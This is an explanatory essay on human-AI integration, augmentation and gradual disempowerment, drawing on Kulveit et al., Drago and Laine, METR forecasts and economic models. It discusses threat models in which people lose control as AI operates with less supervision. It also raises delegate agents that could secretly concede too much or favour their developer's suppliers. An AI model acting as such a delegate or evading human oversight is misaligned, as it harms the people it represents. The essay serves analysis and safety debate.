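# Human-AI Integration and Augmentation as a Way to Preserve Human Agency

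## Why human agency is at risk if AI does most economic work

Human-AI integration is a group of proposals for keeping people involved in economic and political life as artificial intelligence (AI) becomes able to do more of the work. Under some proposals, people would run AI systems much as a manager runs a staff. Others would join people to AI more closely, in the most extreme case through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Supporters hope to preserve human agency, people's capacity to set goals and make outcomes depend on their choices.

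The worry behind these proposals is that people could lose influence over their societies, as well as wages, if AI did most economic work. An employer who cannot run a business without staff has to bargain with them, and a government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated. If machines could do nearly all paid work, these incentives would weaken. This could happen even if no AI system rebelled and no government set out to disenfranchise anyone.

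### Automation, augmentation, directing and merging

Automation means using a machine to do a task in place of a person. A firm that prepares yearly accounts for small companies automates one task if it buys software to sort receipts, and it automates a whole job if it replaces an accountant with a system that produces finished accounts. Augmentation means using a machine so that a person can do more or better work while remaining part of it. For example, an accountant might have an AI search the ledger for odd payments, then ask the client about them. The same software could often serve either purpose.

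Directing AI means using AI systems as tools or staff while person and machine remain separate. The staff would mostly be AI agents, systems that plan and carry out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. The accountant might assign an agent to each of forty clients, decide how cautiously to treat doubtful expenses, and check the results. That would still be human-directed work, meaning that a person sets the goals and makes the main decisions, regardless of who or what carries out the work.

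Merging goes further by coupling a person to AI so closely that proponents expect the two to work as one system. For example, an accountant with a neural implant might sense that an entry is wrong before reading the page, because the AI's output would reach her as something like a hunch. Whether the hunch would count as her own is a question for theories of agency.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

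*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) turned the general worry into an explicit argument. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people step by step, without any sudden takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how far an AI system does what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues apply the term to whole societies. People keep their societies aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because economies, states and cultures cannot run without human labour and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has always had it.

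Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so firms mostly make things that people want. People can afford those things mostly because firms pay them to work, and the share of GDP that goes to labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI replaced human labour, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and firms would produce for whoever or whatever held the money instead.

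States depend on people for staff as well as tax revenue. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials use discretion when they apply a rule. A government that automated its army and offices would no longer face such refusals or depend on officials' discretion.

The risk in culture is less obvious. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. This limited the damage they could do, because an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this limit would disappear once AI systems could create, select and pass on culture among themselves.

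People would allow this mostly because of competition. A company that keeps strict human checks on its AI systems may lose business to one that drops them. Employing people also brings legal obligations, such as minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, and few of these have equivalents for software. Expectations add to this pressure. If students believe that accountancy is about to disappear, fewer of them train for it, which gives accounting firms another reason to buy AI software.

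Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem to the state. The government would gain leverage over citizens who live on its payments, and those citizens would no longer have economic leverage over it. Companies that grow rich on AI can also spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, so losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to keep it in others. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this loss of influence.

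The argument holds even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks it does need a further assumption, that owners will increasingly leave AI systems to act alone because supervision slows them down and slower competitors lose. This assumption matters a great deal for anyone who hopes that people will keep their influence by directing AI. If supervision slows work without improving it, competition will tend to remove it, and owning an AI system will not mean controlling it. But firms have a reason to keep human direction if it makes the results better.

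The argument is weaker when it moves from "the state no longer needs people's work" to "people can no longer steer the state", because elections do not formally depend on whether voters have jobs. No country has automated its workforce, so the closest available evidence comes from countries whose governments get their money from sources other than the population.

### The comparison with oil states

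In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) base their argument on what political scientists call rentier states, which live on rents from a resource, usually oil, rather than on taxes from their citizens. Such a government earns little by building schools or encouraging small businesses. Its income depends on extracting and exporting the resource, so it can neglect people who have no part in that. Many resource-rich countries have slower growth and more poverty than peers with diversified economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

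Drago and Laine predict the same incentives, but stronger, for governments and companies that earn their money from AI. An oil state still needs some human workers, and it has a long-term reason to diversify because the oil may run out. Neither would be true of an economy that ran on AI and robots. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If a country's budget came to depend on AI companies as heavily as these two depend on oil, Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that the country was falling under the curse.

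However, the resource-rich states that Drago and Laine cite treated their citizens differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource rents per head between 1995 and 2014, slightly above 8,000 dollars, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, public services expanded quickly and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, most people stayed in abject poverty, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. The comparison comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain such differences by the threats that rulers see to their own survival. Norway did better than either country, with an oil fund now worth over 1.7 trillion dollars, but it had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil.

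Oil money allows a government to neglect its people but does not force it to, and good institutions seem to protect a population if they are in place before the oil money arrives. This is only limited reassurance for established democracies, because even Norway and Oman still relied on people to staff the police, the army and the civil service. Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much. He puts more weight on the ability of ordinary people to stop work or rebel, which no oil state has fully removed.

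### What exactly could be lost

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, but people live on investments or public payments. They still vote, though politicians rely on AI systems for advice on what to legislate and how to word it. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy by standard measures. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or food supply chains might decay because other uses of the same resources pay better.

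The accountant's case separates income, individual agency and humanity's collective influence, which people often conflate when they talk about "preserving human agency". If her firm dismisses her and the state pays her a stipend equal to her old salary, her income stays the same. Her individual agency shrinks in one respect, because no client's accounts depend on her judgement any more, but it may grow in another, because she has her days to herself. Humanity's collective influence, the extent to which events depend on what people in general choose, barely changes when one accountant stops working, but it could change a great deal if almost everyone did.

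A remedy can therefore succeed in one respect and fail in another. A universal basic income protects people's income but does little for their collective influence. If a few thousand people each commanded vast numbers of AI agents, they would have enormous individual agency, and everyone else would have hardly any.

Collective influence is also the hardest of the three to define. In his response to the paper, the economist Tyler Cowen asked, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Mowshowitz concedes that no single body was ever in charge, but answers that human preferences, unequally weighted, have still shaped events more than anything else has. He adds that systems which failed people badly enough broke down or had to change. This is a modest kind of control, closer to the power to reject outcomes than to direct them.

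### How far firms have gone

This argument depends on a forecast that AI will become able to do most work and that employers will then use it in place of people. Adoption data can show how far this process has gone, but it can't establish how far it will go.

The main American source on business use of AI is a US Census Bureau survey sent every two weeks to 200,000 businesses (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). It first asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, which brought in simple uses such as drafting emails, and the figure jumped.

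On the broader question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of Census data compiled by the consultancy Kent Applied. The latest figure, for the two weeks to November 1, is 25.0%, but it is harder to interpret because an executive order had meanwhile led the Census Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first results after the change, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

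Because large firms adopt AI more often, counting firms understates how many people work where AI is used. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Most of this use was narrow, with 57% of adopting firms using AI in three or fewer business functions. Other surveys report much higher adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

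The surveys agree more about jobs. Tabarrok notes that when the Census Bureau asked firms last winter how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Nine in ten of the executives in the four-country survey likewise reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. They expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years. These answers are strong evidence against any claim that mass replacement has already happened, but weaker evidence against the forecast. Drago and Laine expect firms to begin by hiring fewer juniors, and a firm that shifts its hiring towards senior staff could truthfully report no change in total employment.

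### Whether losing power would be bad

Someone can accept the whole forecast and still deny that the outcome would be a disaster. Defenders of this view compare humans to the aristocracy, which lost much of its influence during the industrial revolution. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the economy was growing, and most other people gained. Humans might lose influence to AI systems in the same peaceful way. They would still own land, businesses and shares, and could live on them as retirees do now. The law would protect them, as it already protects individuals against a society that could easily overpower them. And if AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, a future that also goes well for them may be better, on an impartial view, than one that keeps humans in charge whatever the consequences.

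Kulveit and colleagues refer to the same history through an essay by Beren Millidge, who draws the opposite lesson from it. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning capital did not preserve its position while the economy was changing fast. If AI systems or the firms they run earn better returns than human investors do, the human share of wealth will keep falling even if nobody steals anything.

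The comparison with retirees is also doubtful, because they live under laws that other humans make and enforce, in an economy that still has to feed its human workers. Displaced aristocrats could at least take up the occupations of the people who had overtaken them. Humans whom AI outperformed at everything would not have that option, and their property rights would depend on institutions that no longer needed them.

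This reply does not refute the moral claim that, if AI systems have interests that count, a smaller human share is no injustice in itself. Kulveit and colleagues would still call it a loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own ends, however well they lived. But the optimistic picture also depends on legal protection lasting for generations after the people it protects have lost their bargaining power, and the history of the aristocracy gives no reason to expect that.

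### Telling augmentation from displacement

If people must stay useful to keep their influence, augmentation looks like the natural remedy, and Drago and Laine are among those who recommend it. Kulveit and colleagues are more guarded, and list as an open research question how to tell AI that benefits people by augmenting them from AI that displaces their influence.

Suppose an accountant used to prepare forty sets of accounts a year. AI agents now do the preparation, and she signs four hundred, with the same title and salary. She might overrule the agents on doubtful expenses and so improve her clients' accounts. Or she might sign whatever arrives, because she has no time to read it or can no longer tell when it is wrong. In both cases, a survey would record that the firm uses AI with no effect on employment, which makes it hard to tell whether she still influences the accounts she signs.

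Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. These measures would detect a firm that had removed all its people, but they would miss an accountant whose signature had become a formality, since on paper she still makes the decision. Finding out whether she still adds anything would require comparing the accounts she signs with those the AI agents would have produced without her.

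## Proposals for people to direct AI systems

Anyone who proposes that people should direct AI has to explain what the person would contribute. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who became a leading figure in computing, gave an early answer in his 1960 essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He proposed that people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. He estimated that this partnership would last about fifteen years before machines could do much important thinking alone, though he added that it might last ten or five hundred.

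The engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later helped invent the computer mouse, wanted to make people better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems. His 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* treated the computer as one aid among several, alongside language, working methods and training, so people would have to learn new ways of working as well as use new machines.

AI systems can now try to form many of the hypotheses and make many of the judgements that Licklider left to people. Newer proposals therefore have to either give people other work or keep them in control of AI that does the work for them.

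### Drago and Laine's two stages

Drago and Laine offer the most detailed programme, which divides the future into two stages. In the near term, people and AI would specialise in different tasks and depend on each other. Later, as AI improved, fewer people could compete with it, and the human role would shift towards owning AI systems, delegating work to them and setting the values they serve. People would probably also still maintain relationships with one another and deal with the legal system.

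People who are still useful can earn money, build up skills and data, and start businesses, so they could enter the later stage owning part of the AI economy. If AI replaced them first, ownership would stay with a few AI companies and their suppliers. Drago and Laine therefore want to prolong the near-term stage for as long as possible. They also want to allow time for a political response, and cite Russia's "shock therapy" of the 1990s, a rapid economic transition that let a small group of oligarchs seize the country's resources.

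To keep people useful, Drago and Laine propose building AI that does only part of an agent's job and leaves the rest to people. They break agency down into goals, awareness of the situation, planning, implementation and action, which AI companies increasingly try to combine in one system. An accountant's software, for example, might work out three ways to treat a disputed expense but leave her to choose one and file it. Better interfaces, augmented-reality displays and eventually non-invasive brain-computer interfaces would help her direct such systems without slowing them down.

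Drago and Laine compare the human role to that of a chief executive. A company needs its chief executive even if someone else on the staff is better at each thing she does. People might likewise stay in charge of AI systems that outperform them at most tasks, contributing taste, strategy, an understanding of context and the ability to handle exceptions. Drago and Laine also draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that running an economy takes local, unwritten knowledge that no central planner can collect. If that stays true, many people directing their own AI systems should manage an economy better than a few systems controlling everything.

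The comparison shows that a leader need not be the best at any single task, but it doesn't show that the leader has to be human. In an earlier essay in the same series, Drago and Laine themselves imagine AI taking over a firm from the most junior jobs upwards. In the last and most speculative step, the board replaces the firm's executives with AI too, because they forget things and cannot follow everything the firm does. The comparison therefore depends on Drago and Laine's hope that long-range planning, taste and local knowledge will keep human chief executives ahead for years.

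Drago and Laine also want people to own the AI they direct. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would let a small firm adapt a model to its own knowledge. The accountant could train one on twenty years of her own decisions, keep those records away from the large AI companies, and perhaps sell access to them. Drago and Laine argue that once AI can cheaply draw any conclusion from a set of data, whoever holds the data has something valuable to sell. The same might be true in robotics, where many manufacturers would each hold data about their own machines, though Drago and Laine admit that one algorithmic breakthrough could end this advantage.

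A system that costs $20,000 a year could be cheap enough for a company to replace an employee with it, but too expensive for that employee to use herself. Drago and Laine expect open-weight models to lower such prices. They also propose that governments ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on company boards, or holding top executive posts.

This programme describes how people could keep some economic influence. To show that it works, we would need evidence that a person with partial AI does better than a complete agent, and that firms then keep the person. Drago and Laine offer one piece of market evidence, the coding tool Cursor, which kept the programmer in charge and was the fastest-growing AI start-up when they wrote in April 2025. Its growth showed that customers wanted such a tool while agents were still poor at long tasks, but not whether they would still want it once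 agents improved. Drago and Laine concede that complete agents may be the most competitive design in the long run.

They acknowledge that augmentation is not a permanent fix. It might also raise the rewards for exceptional talent and leave most people behind. They hope to gain time for a healthy democracy, with more knowledge and better AI, to work out what to do next.

### How much time is left

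Drago and Laine estimated this time from the work of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR gives AI systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a human expert would take to do each. It then fits a curve to show how a system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses a chosen success rate. A system with an 80% horizon of one hour has about an 80% chance of completing a task that takes an expert an hour.

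METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), reported that leading models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. From this trend, Drago and Laine calculated in April 2025 that AI would need almost seven years, until early 2032, to reach a one-month horizon at 80% success, and almost nine years to reach a one-year horizon. They thought breakthroughs would probably bring the one-month date forward, and claimed only that people had "at least a few years".

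A year later, the same sum gave a much earlier date. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running chart, put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. By then the doubling time was about four months. If a working month is 167 hours, the number of doublings still needed is

log₂(167 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 5.75

At four months each, 5.75 doublings take 23 months, so a horizon of one working month would arrive in spring 2028. Drago and Laine do not say whether they mean a working month or a calendar month. A calendar month, about 730 hours, would take 7.9 doublings and move the date to around the end of 2028. Either way, their seven years shrink by more than three, not counting the year that had already passed.

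This calculation extends a trend well beyond the range METR can measure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, and a working month is ten times as long. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set contains few very long tasks, and that METR has more often guessed the human times for those than measured them. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

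The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for the much newer GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made progress look faster, although the models had not changed. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress accelerated on three measures, but all three are heavily weighted toward programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

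### Newer measurements of longer and messier work

METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

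These results fit Drago and Laine's prediction that AI would take longer to learn vague, context-dependent tasks than well-defined software tasks. They reasoned that developers would struggle to collect data on vague tasks or to reward success automatically. However, the results came from only a few exercises, and models may improve at those too.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest a larger gap between tests and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's tasks. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. METR-style forecasts for current models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR times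 a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster, which would explain part of the gap but not all of it.

The table repeats the calculation with different starting points and doubling times.

| Starting point | Month | Doubling time | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 h 6 min on METR's tasks, May 2026 | working | 4 months | 23 months | spring 2028 |
| 3 h 6 min on METR's tasks, May 2026 | calendar | 4 months | 32 months | around the end of 2028 |
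| 3 h 6 min on METR's tasks, May 2026 | working | 7 months | 40 months | autumn 2029 |
| 16 min on OpenAI's own tasks, October 2026 | working | 4 months | 37 months | late 2029 |
| 16 min on OpenAI's own tasks, October 2026 | working | 7 months | 65 months | spring 2032 |

Using OpenAI's own tasks and the older doubling time moves the date back almost exactly to where Drago and Laine put it. Even that could be too early, because Naam finds OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He also puts Mythos Preview at four hours on METR's chart instead of 3 hours and 6 minutes, but this would change the earliest date by only about six weeks.

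Progress on real work has still been quick. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of such tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the results varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% at writing the software that runs models for users.

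Other recent evidence suggests that people still have a role. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

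An AI with a one-month time horizon at 80% success would still fail at one in five month-long tasks, so a person who could spot the failures would be worth paying. But a firm might replace a worker much earlier if most of her tasks were short. Drago and Laine can use time horizons to estimate how fast one human advantage is shrinking, but not to predict when employers will stop needing people.

### Cyborgism

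AI safety researchers proposed cyborgism in 2023 as a way for people to use AI without handing decisions to it. They wanted to speed up AI alignment research but worried that the obvious method, building automated research assistants, would also speed up the development of dangerous autonomous agents.

Proponents of cyborgism would use a base model, which is a language model that has had only its first round of training, on a huge amount of text. A base model predicts how a text will continue. It can continue a detective story or a mathematical argument without having the goal that the detective succeed or the argument be right. Companies usually train a base model further to follow instructions and stay on task, but these proponents would skip that training and have a person provide the goals.

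Loom is a program that lets a user direct a language model by choosing among its outputs. The user writes an opening, and the model generates several continuations. She picks one, edits it if she likes, and asks for more from that point. She can return to any earlier point and try another branch, so the text grows into a tree. When the model strays from the subject or makes a mistake, she abandons that branch. After many such choices, the text can follow her purposes closely even if she has written little of it, and she has also learned a good deal about how the model tends to behave.

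Proponents of having people direct base models argue that the two have opposite weaknesses. A base model drifts off topic and has no lasting aim, while most people can keep to a purpose fairly easily. People are slower at producing variations and know far less text. Training the model to overcome its weaknesses would make it more like an agent, and proponents think it would also narrow the range of things it could do.

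Proponents accept that their method may not be useful for long. Its stated purpose is to get as much useful thinking as possible out of AI before powerful agents disempower people. They admit that most of the evidence for it is anecdotal. One proponent worked intensively with the early model GPT-3 for about six months and reported that this gave little direct help with alignment research, although it taught them a lot about language models.

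The human part also limits how fast the work can go. Even if AI does a share *p* of a project instantly, a person doing the rest at her usual speed means the whole project goes at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That is twice as fast if AI does half the work and ten times as fast if it does 90%. Because the person accounts for all the remaining time, the competitive pressure against human supervision that Mowshowitz describes grows as AI takes on more of the work.

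The method could undermine itself in another way. Every time a user chooses one branch over another, she creates a record of her judgement, and a developer could use those records to train a model to imitate it. Proponents recognise this temptation and compare it to missile design, where better shape and aim help only up to a point, and the next improvement is to let the missile steer itself.

AI companies have mostly done the opposite since 2023. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with the recent gains in coding and mathematics, and companies use it to make models better at completing tasks by themselves. Language models without goals of their own are therefore no longer typical of the systems people use at work.

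### AI delegates

A person using Loom has to be present for every step. An AI delegate would act for her when she is absent or when events move too fast for her to follow. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such delegates because they might represent people's interests faithfully while keeping up with the competition that displaces people.

Drago and Laine describe an economic version for their later stage. Each agent would belong to one person and be closely tailored to her preferences. It would trade, negotiate and work on her behalf, and she would receive the income. The state would tax her rather than the agent. Most alignment researchers try to align AI with general human values or a company's rules, and assume that following instructions is enough to adapt it to an individual user. Drago and Laine think this is too coarse for an agent that has to act for someone in most parts of the economy.

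In politics, a delegate could tell lawmakers what its owner would want in much more detail than an opinion poll could. Drago and Laine cite Talk to the City, an AI Objectives Institute project that collects detailed views from large groups, as an early example of richer public feedback. However, collecting people's views is a much smaller task than negotiating for them.

Drago and Laine expect the agents' earnings to depend on their owners' judgement, taste and unwritten knowledge, which would keep the owners involved in producing value. This seems unlikely to last, because a good delegate learns its owner's judgement and taste so that it no longer has to ask her. If an accountant's delegate can predict what she would decide about any expense, the client needs only the delegate. She would still receive the income, but only because she legally owned the delegate, and the intelligence curse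 puts that legal protection in doubt.

Delegates would also be difficult to check. Someone who can't follow a negotiation between two AI systems may not notice that her own system conceded too much, or that its developer designed it to favour certain suppliers. Owners of more powerful delegates might regularly beat everyone else. Drago and Laine are unsure how serious that would be, because they know of no general reason to expect either increasing or diminishing returns to extra intelligence.

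### Tools that automate and tools that collaborate

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (*The Atlantic*, 2025), MIT economist David Autor and Google's James Manyika make a more modest proposal. They want designers to build AI that collaborates with doctors, teachers, lawyers and building contractors wherever it can't yet do the whole job.

An automation tool, such as a dishwasher or a car's automatic gearbox, works without supervision and makes the user's skill unnecessary for its task. A collaboration tool, such as a stethoscope or a chainsaw, is of little use, or even dangerous, without skill. Many products combine the two, and AI can serve either purpose. But Autor and Manyika argue that it can't serve both at once in the same task, and that a failed automation tool usually makes a poor collaboration tool.

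They illustrate this with an aircraft's autopilot. On Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, as its designers had intended. Because the autopilot handled routine flight, the pilots had little recent practice at flying by hand when they suddenly had to do it, with at least nineteen warning and caution messages to interpret. They stalled a working aircraft, and it crashed.

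A head-up display instead projects the plane's direction, pitch, speed and power onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who keeps flying the plane. If the display fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls. Autor and Manyika report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when automatic systems land the plane.

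They see the same mistake in CheXpert, an AI tool that reads medical scans. Its designers built it to make a diagnosis as a radiologist would, but it had no access to the patient's history or conversations with the doctor. When its diagnosis differed from the radiologist's, the radiologist could only accept or overrule it, with no way to find out why they differed.

This distinction shows a problem with the idea of people as chief executives of AI teams. Someone who sets a goal, leaves an agent to work for hours and then approves the result is more like a pilot using autopilot than one using a head-up display. She has formal authority but gets little practice at the work, and she must step in when something unusual goes wrong. Drago and Laine's partial agents partly avoid this problem by leaving some steps to the person, but it remains in their later stage, when people mainly own and delegate.

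Autor and Manyika would accept full automation wherever it works reliably, and call it ridiculous to collaborate with a car's gearbox. In August 2025 they thought AI would probably not be ready for full automation in a meaningful sense for most of the next decade. Their advice is therefore conditional, much like Drago and Laine's, and does not reserve a role for people once automation becomes reliable.

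### What AI companies promise and sell

Some AI companies describe their goals in similar terms. On May 1, 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company wanted to build tools "to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, a critical essay in The Nation, presents this statement alongside his earlier claims that "entire classes of jobs will go away" and that merging with machines may be humanity's best chance of surviving superintelligence.

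OpenAI's products can also take on whole assignments. On November 17, 2026, it launched the models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants Astra to do jobs like preparing investment memos and valuation spreadsheets, where the model must first choose the relevant figures from its source files. An analyst with such a model could study more companies, or her employer could hire fewer analysts. We can't tell from Altman's statement which will happen, because the customer decides how to use the product.

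For now, customers have a reason to keep someone who can check an AI system's work. OpenAI says that on a test using real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, which means it failed at least once on each of the others. OpenAI's researchers face the same problem on a larger scale. TechRadar reports that their median daily spending on coding agents reached $2,400 in October, and that the agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. OpenAI says that people remain central to its research, but one of its main measures of progress is the share of tasks that agents complete without people.

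## What economic models say about the value of the human part

A person who catches an AI system's mistakes can be useful to her employer without earning much. Her pay depends on how much worse the result would be without her and how cheaply the employer could replace her. A machine is a complement if it makes human work more valuable and a substitute if it replaces that work. A bulldozer complements the builder who drives it and replaces the men who used to dig with shovels. Economic models can show when people who work with AI keep their wages and bargaining power, but the results depend heavily on assumptions about what AI will be unable to do.

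### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson warns against building AI that imitates people, because the better a machine imitates workers, the more easily it can replace them. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers have treated such imitation as their goal ever since.

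Workers have bargaining power when they control something that production needs. For most of history this was knowledge, which an employer could hire but not own. No one person can know everything needed to run even a medium-sized business, so firms had to spread knowledge, and with it some power, among many people. An accountant who leaves her firm takes twenty years of knowledge about its clients with her, but the firm could keep, copy or sell a model trained on her work.

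Like Kulveit and colleagues, Brynjolfsson warns that people who lived on payments from an automated economy would have little leverage over those who controlled it. He uses the term "Turing Trap" for a situation in which people without power cannot improve their position.

He argues that three groups have too strong an incentive to automate. Researchers like to copy human skills because they know the task is possible and can easily measure success. Managers find it simpler to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process, and labour is usually their largest cost. Policymakers tax work more heavily than capital. If one company makes a billion dollars in profit with a thousand employees and another makes the same profit with none, both may owe the same corporate tax, but only the first brings in payroll and income taxes on its workers' wages. In 2021 the top US federal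 rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

Brynjolfsson thinks these incentives are excessive because employers don't pay the full cost of replacing people. When a worker loses her income, her family and town suffer too. He also believes that augmentation creates more value in the long run. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had plenty of leisure and pottery but no modern medicine. Median hourly pay has risen more than tenfold since 1820, largely because new tools made workers more productive.

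This history shows that augmentation paid well when no machine could do most of what people do. Brynjolfsson cites a 2018 study of 950 occupations that found none in which machine learning could do every task, but the study predates today's language models. His claim about taxes is easier to test. If a country taxed labour and capital equally and its firms automated just as much as before, the tax system would not be an important cause of automation.

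Brynjolfsson proposes more equal taxes, support for training, and benchmarks that reward AI for doing with people what neither could do alone. He doesn't want to slow technology down, and he concedes that officials can't tell in advance which inventions will augment people.

### One worker's substitute is another's complement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, reply that it matters more whose skills AI imitates than whether it imitates people. London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps made this knowledge available to anyone with a phone, and taxi drivers' wages fell. But the same maps let millions of people drive for companies like Uber. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone.

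Agrawal and colleagues build on a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which a service requires two tasks:

Y = min(y₁, y₂)

Here y₁ is the amount done of a task that requires a rare skill, such as navigating, and y₂ is the amount done of a common task, such as driving. Output Y equals the smaller of the two, so more driving doesn't increase output if nobody can navigate.

Each worker has two hours. A skilled worker spends one on each task and produces one unit of output. Other workers navigate so badly that no firm hires them. Now AI takes over navigation at a cost of *c* per unit, which frees everyone to spend both hours driving. But splitting the job between a person and a machine wastes a share *β* of the output, so each worker produces, after paying for the AI,

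2(1 − β)(1 − c)

If β is 0.4 and *c* is 0.3, this comes to 0.84. In this example, workers can earn 0.6 elsewhere in the same two hours, and there are two unskilled workers for every skilled one. Before AI, the skilled worker earned between 0.6 and 1. Afterwards all three can earn up to 0.84, so the unskilled workers gain and a skilled worker who used to earn the maximum loses. Total pay in the industry rises from at most 1 to as much as 2.52. Agrawal and colleagues call this a Turing Transformation.

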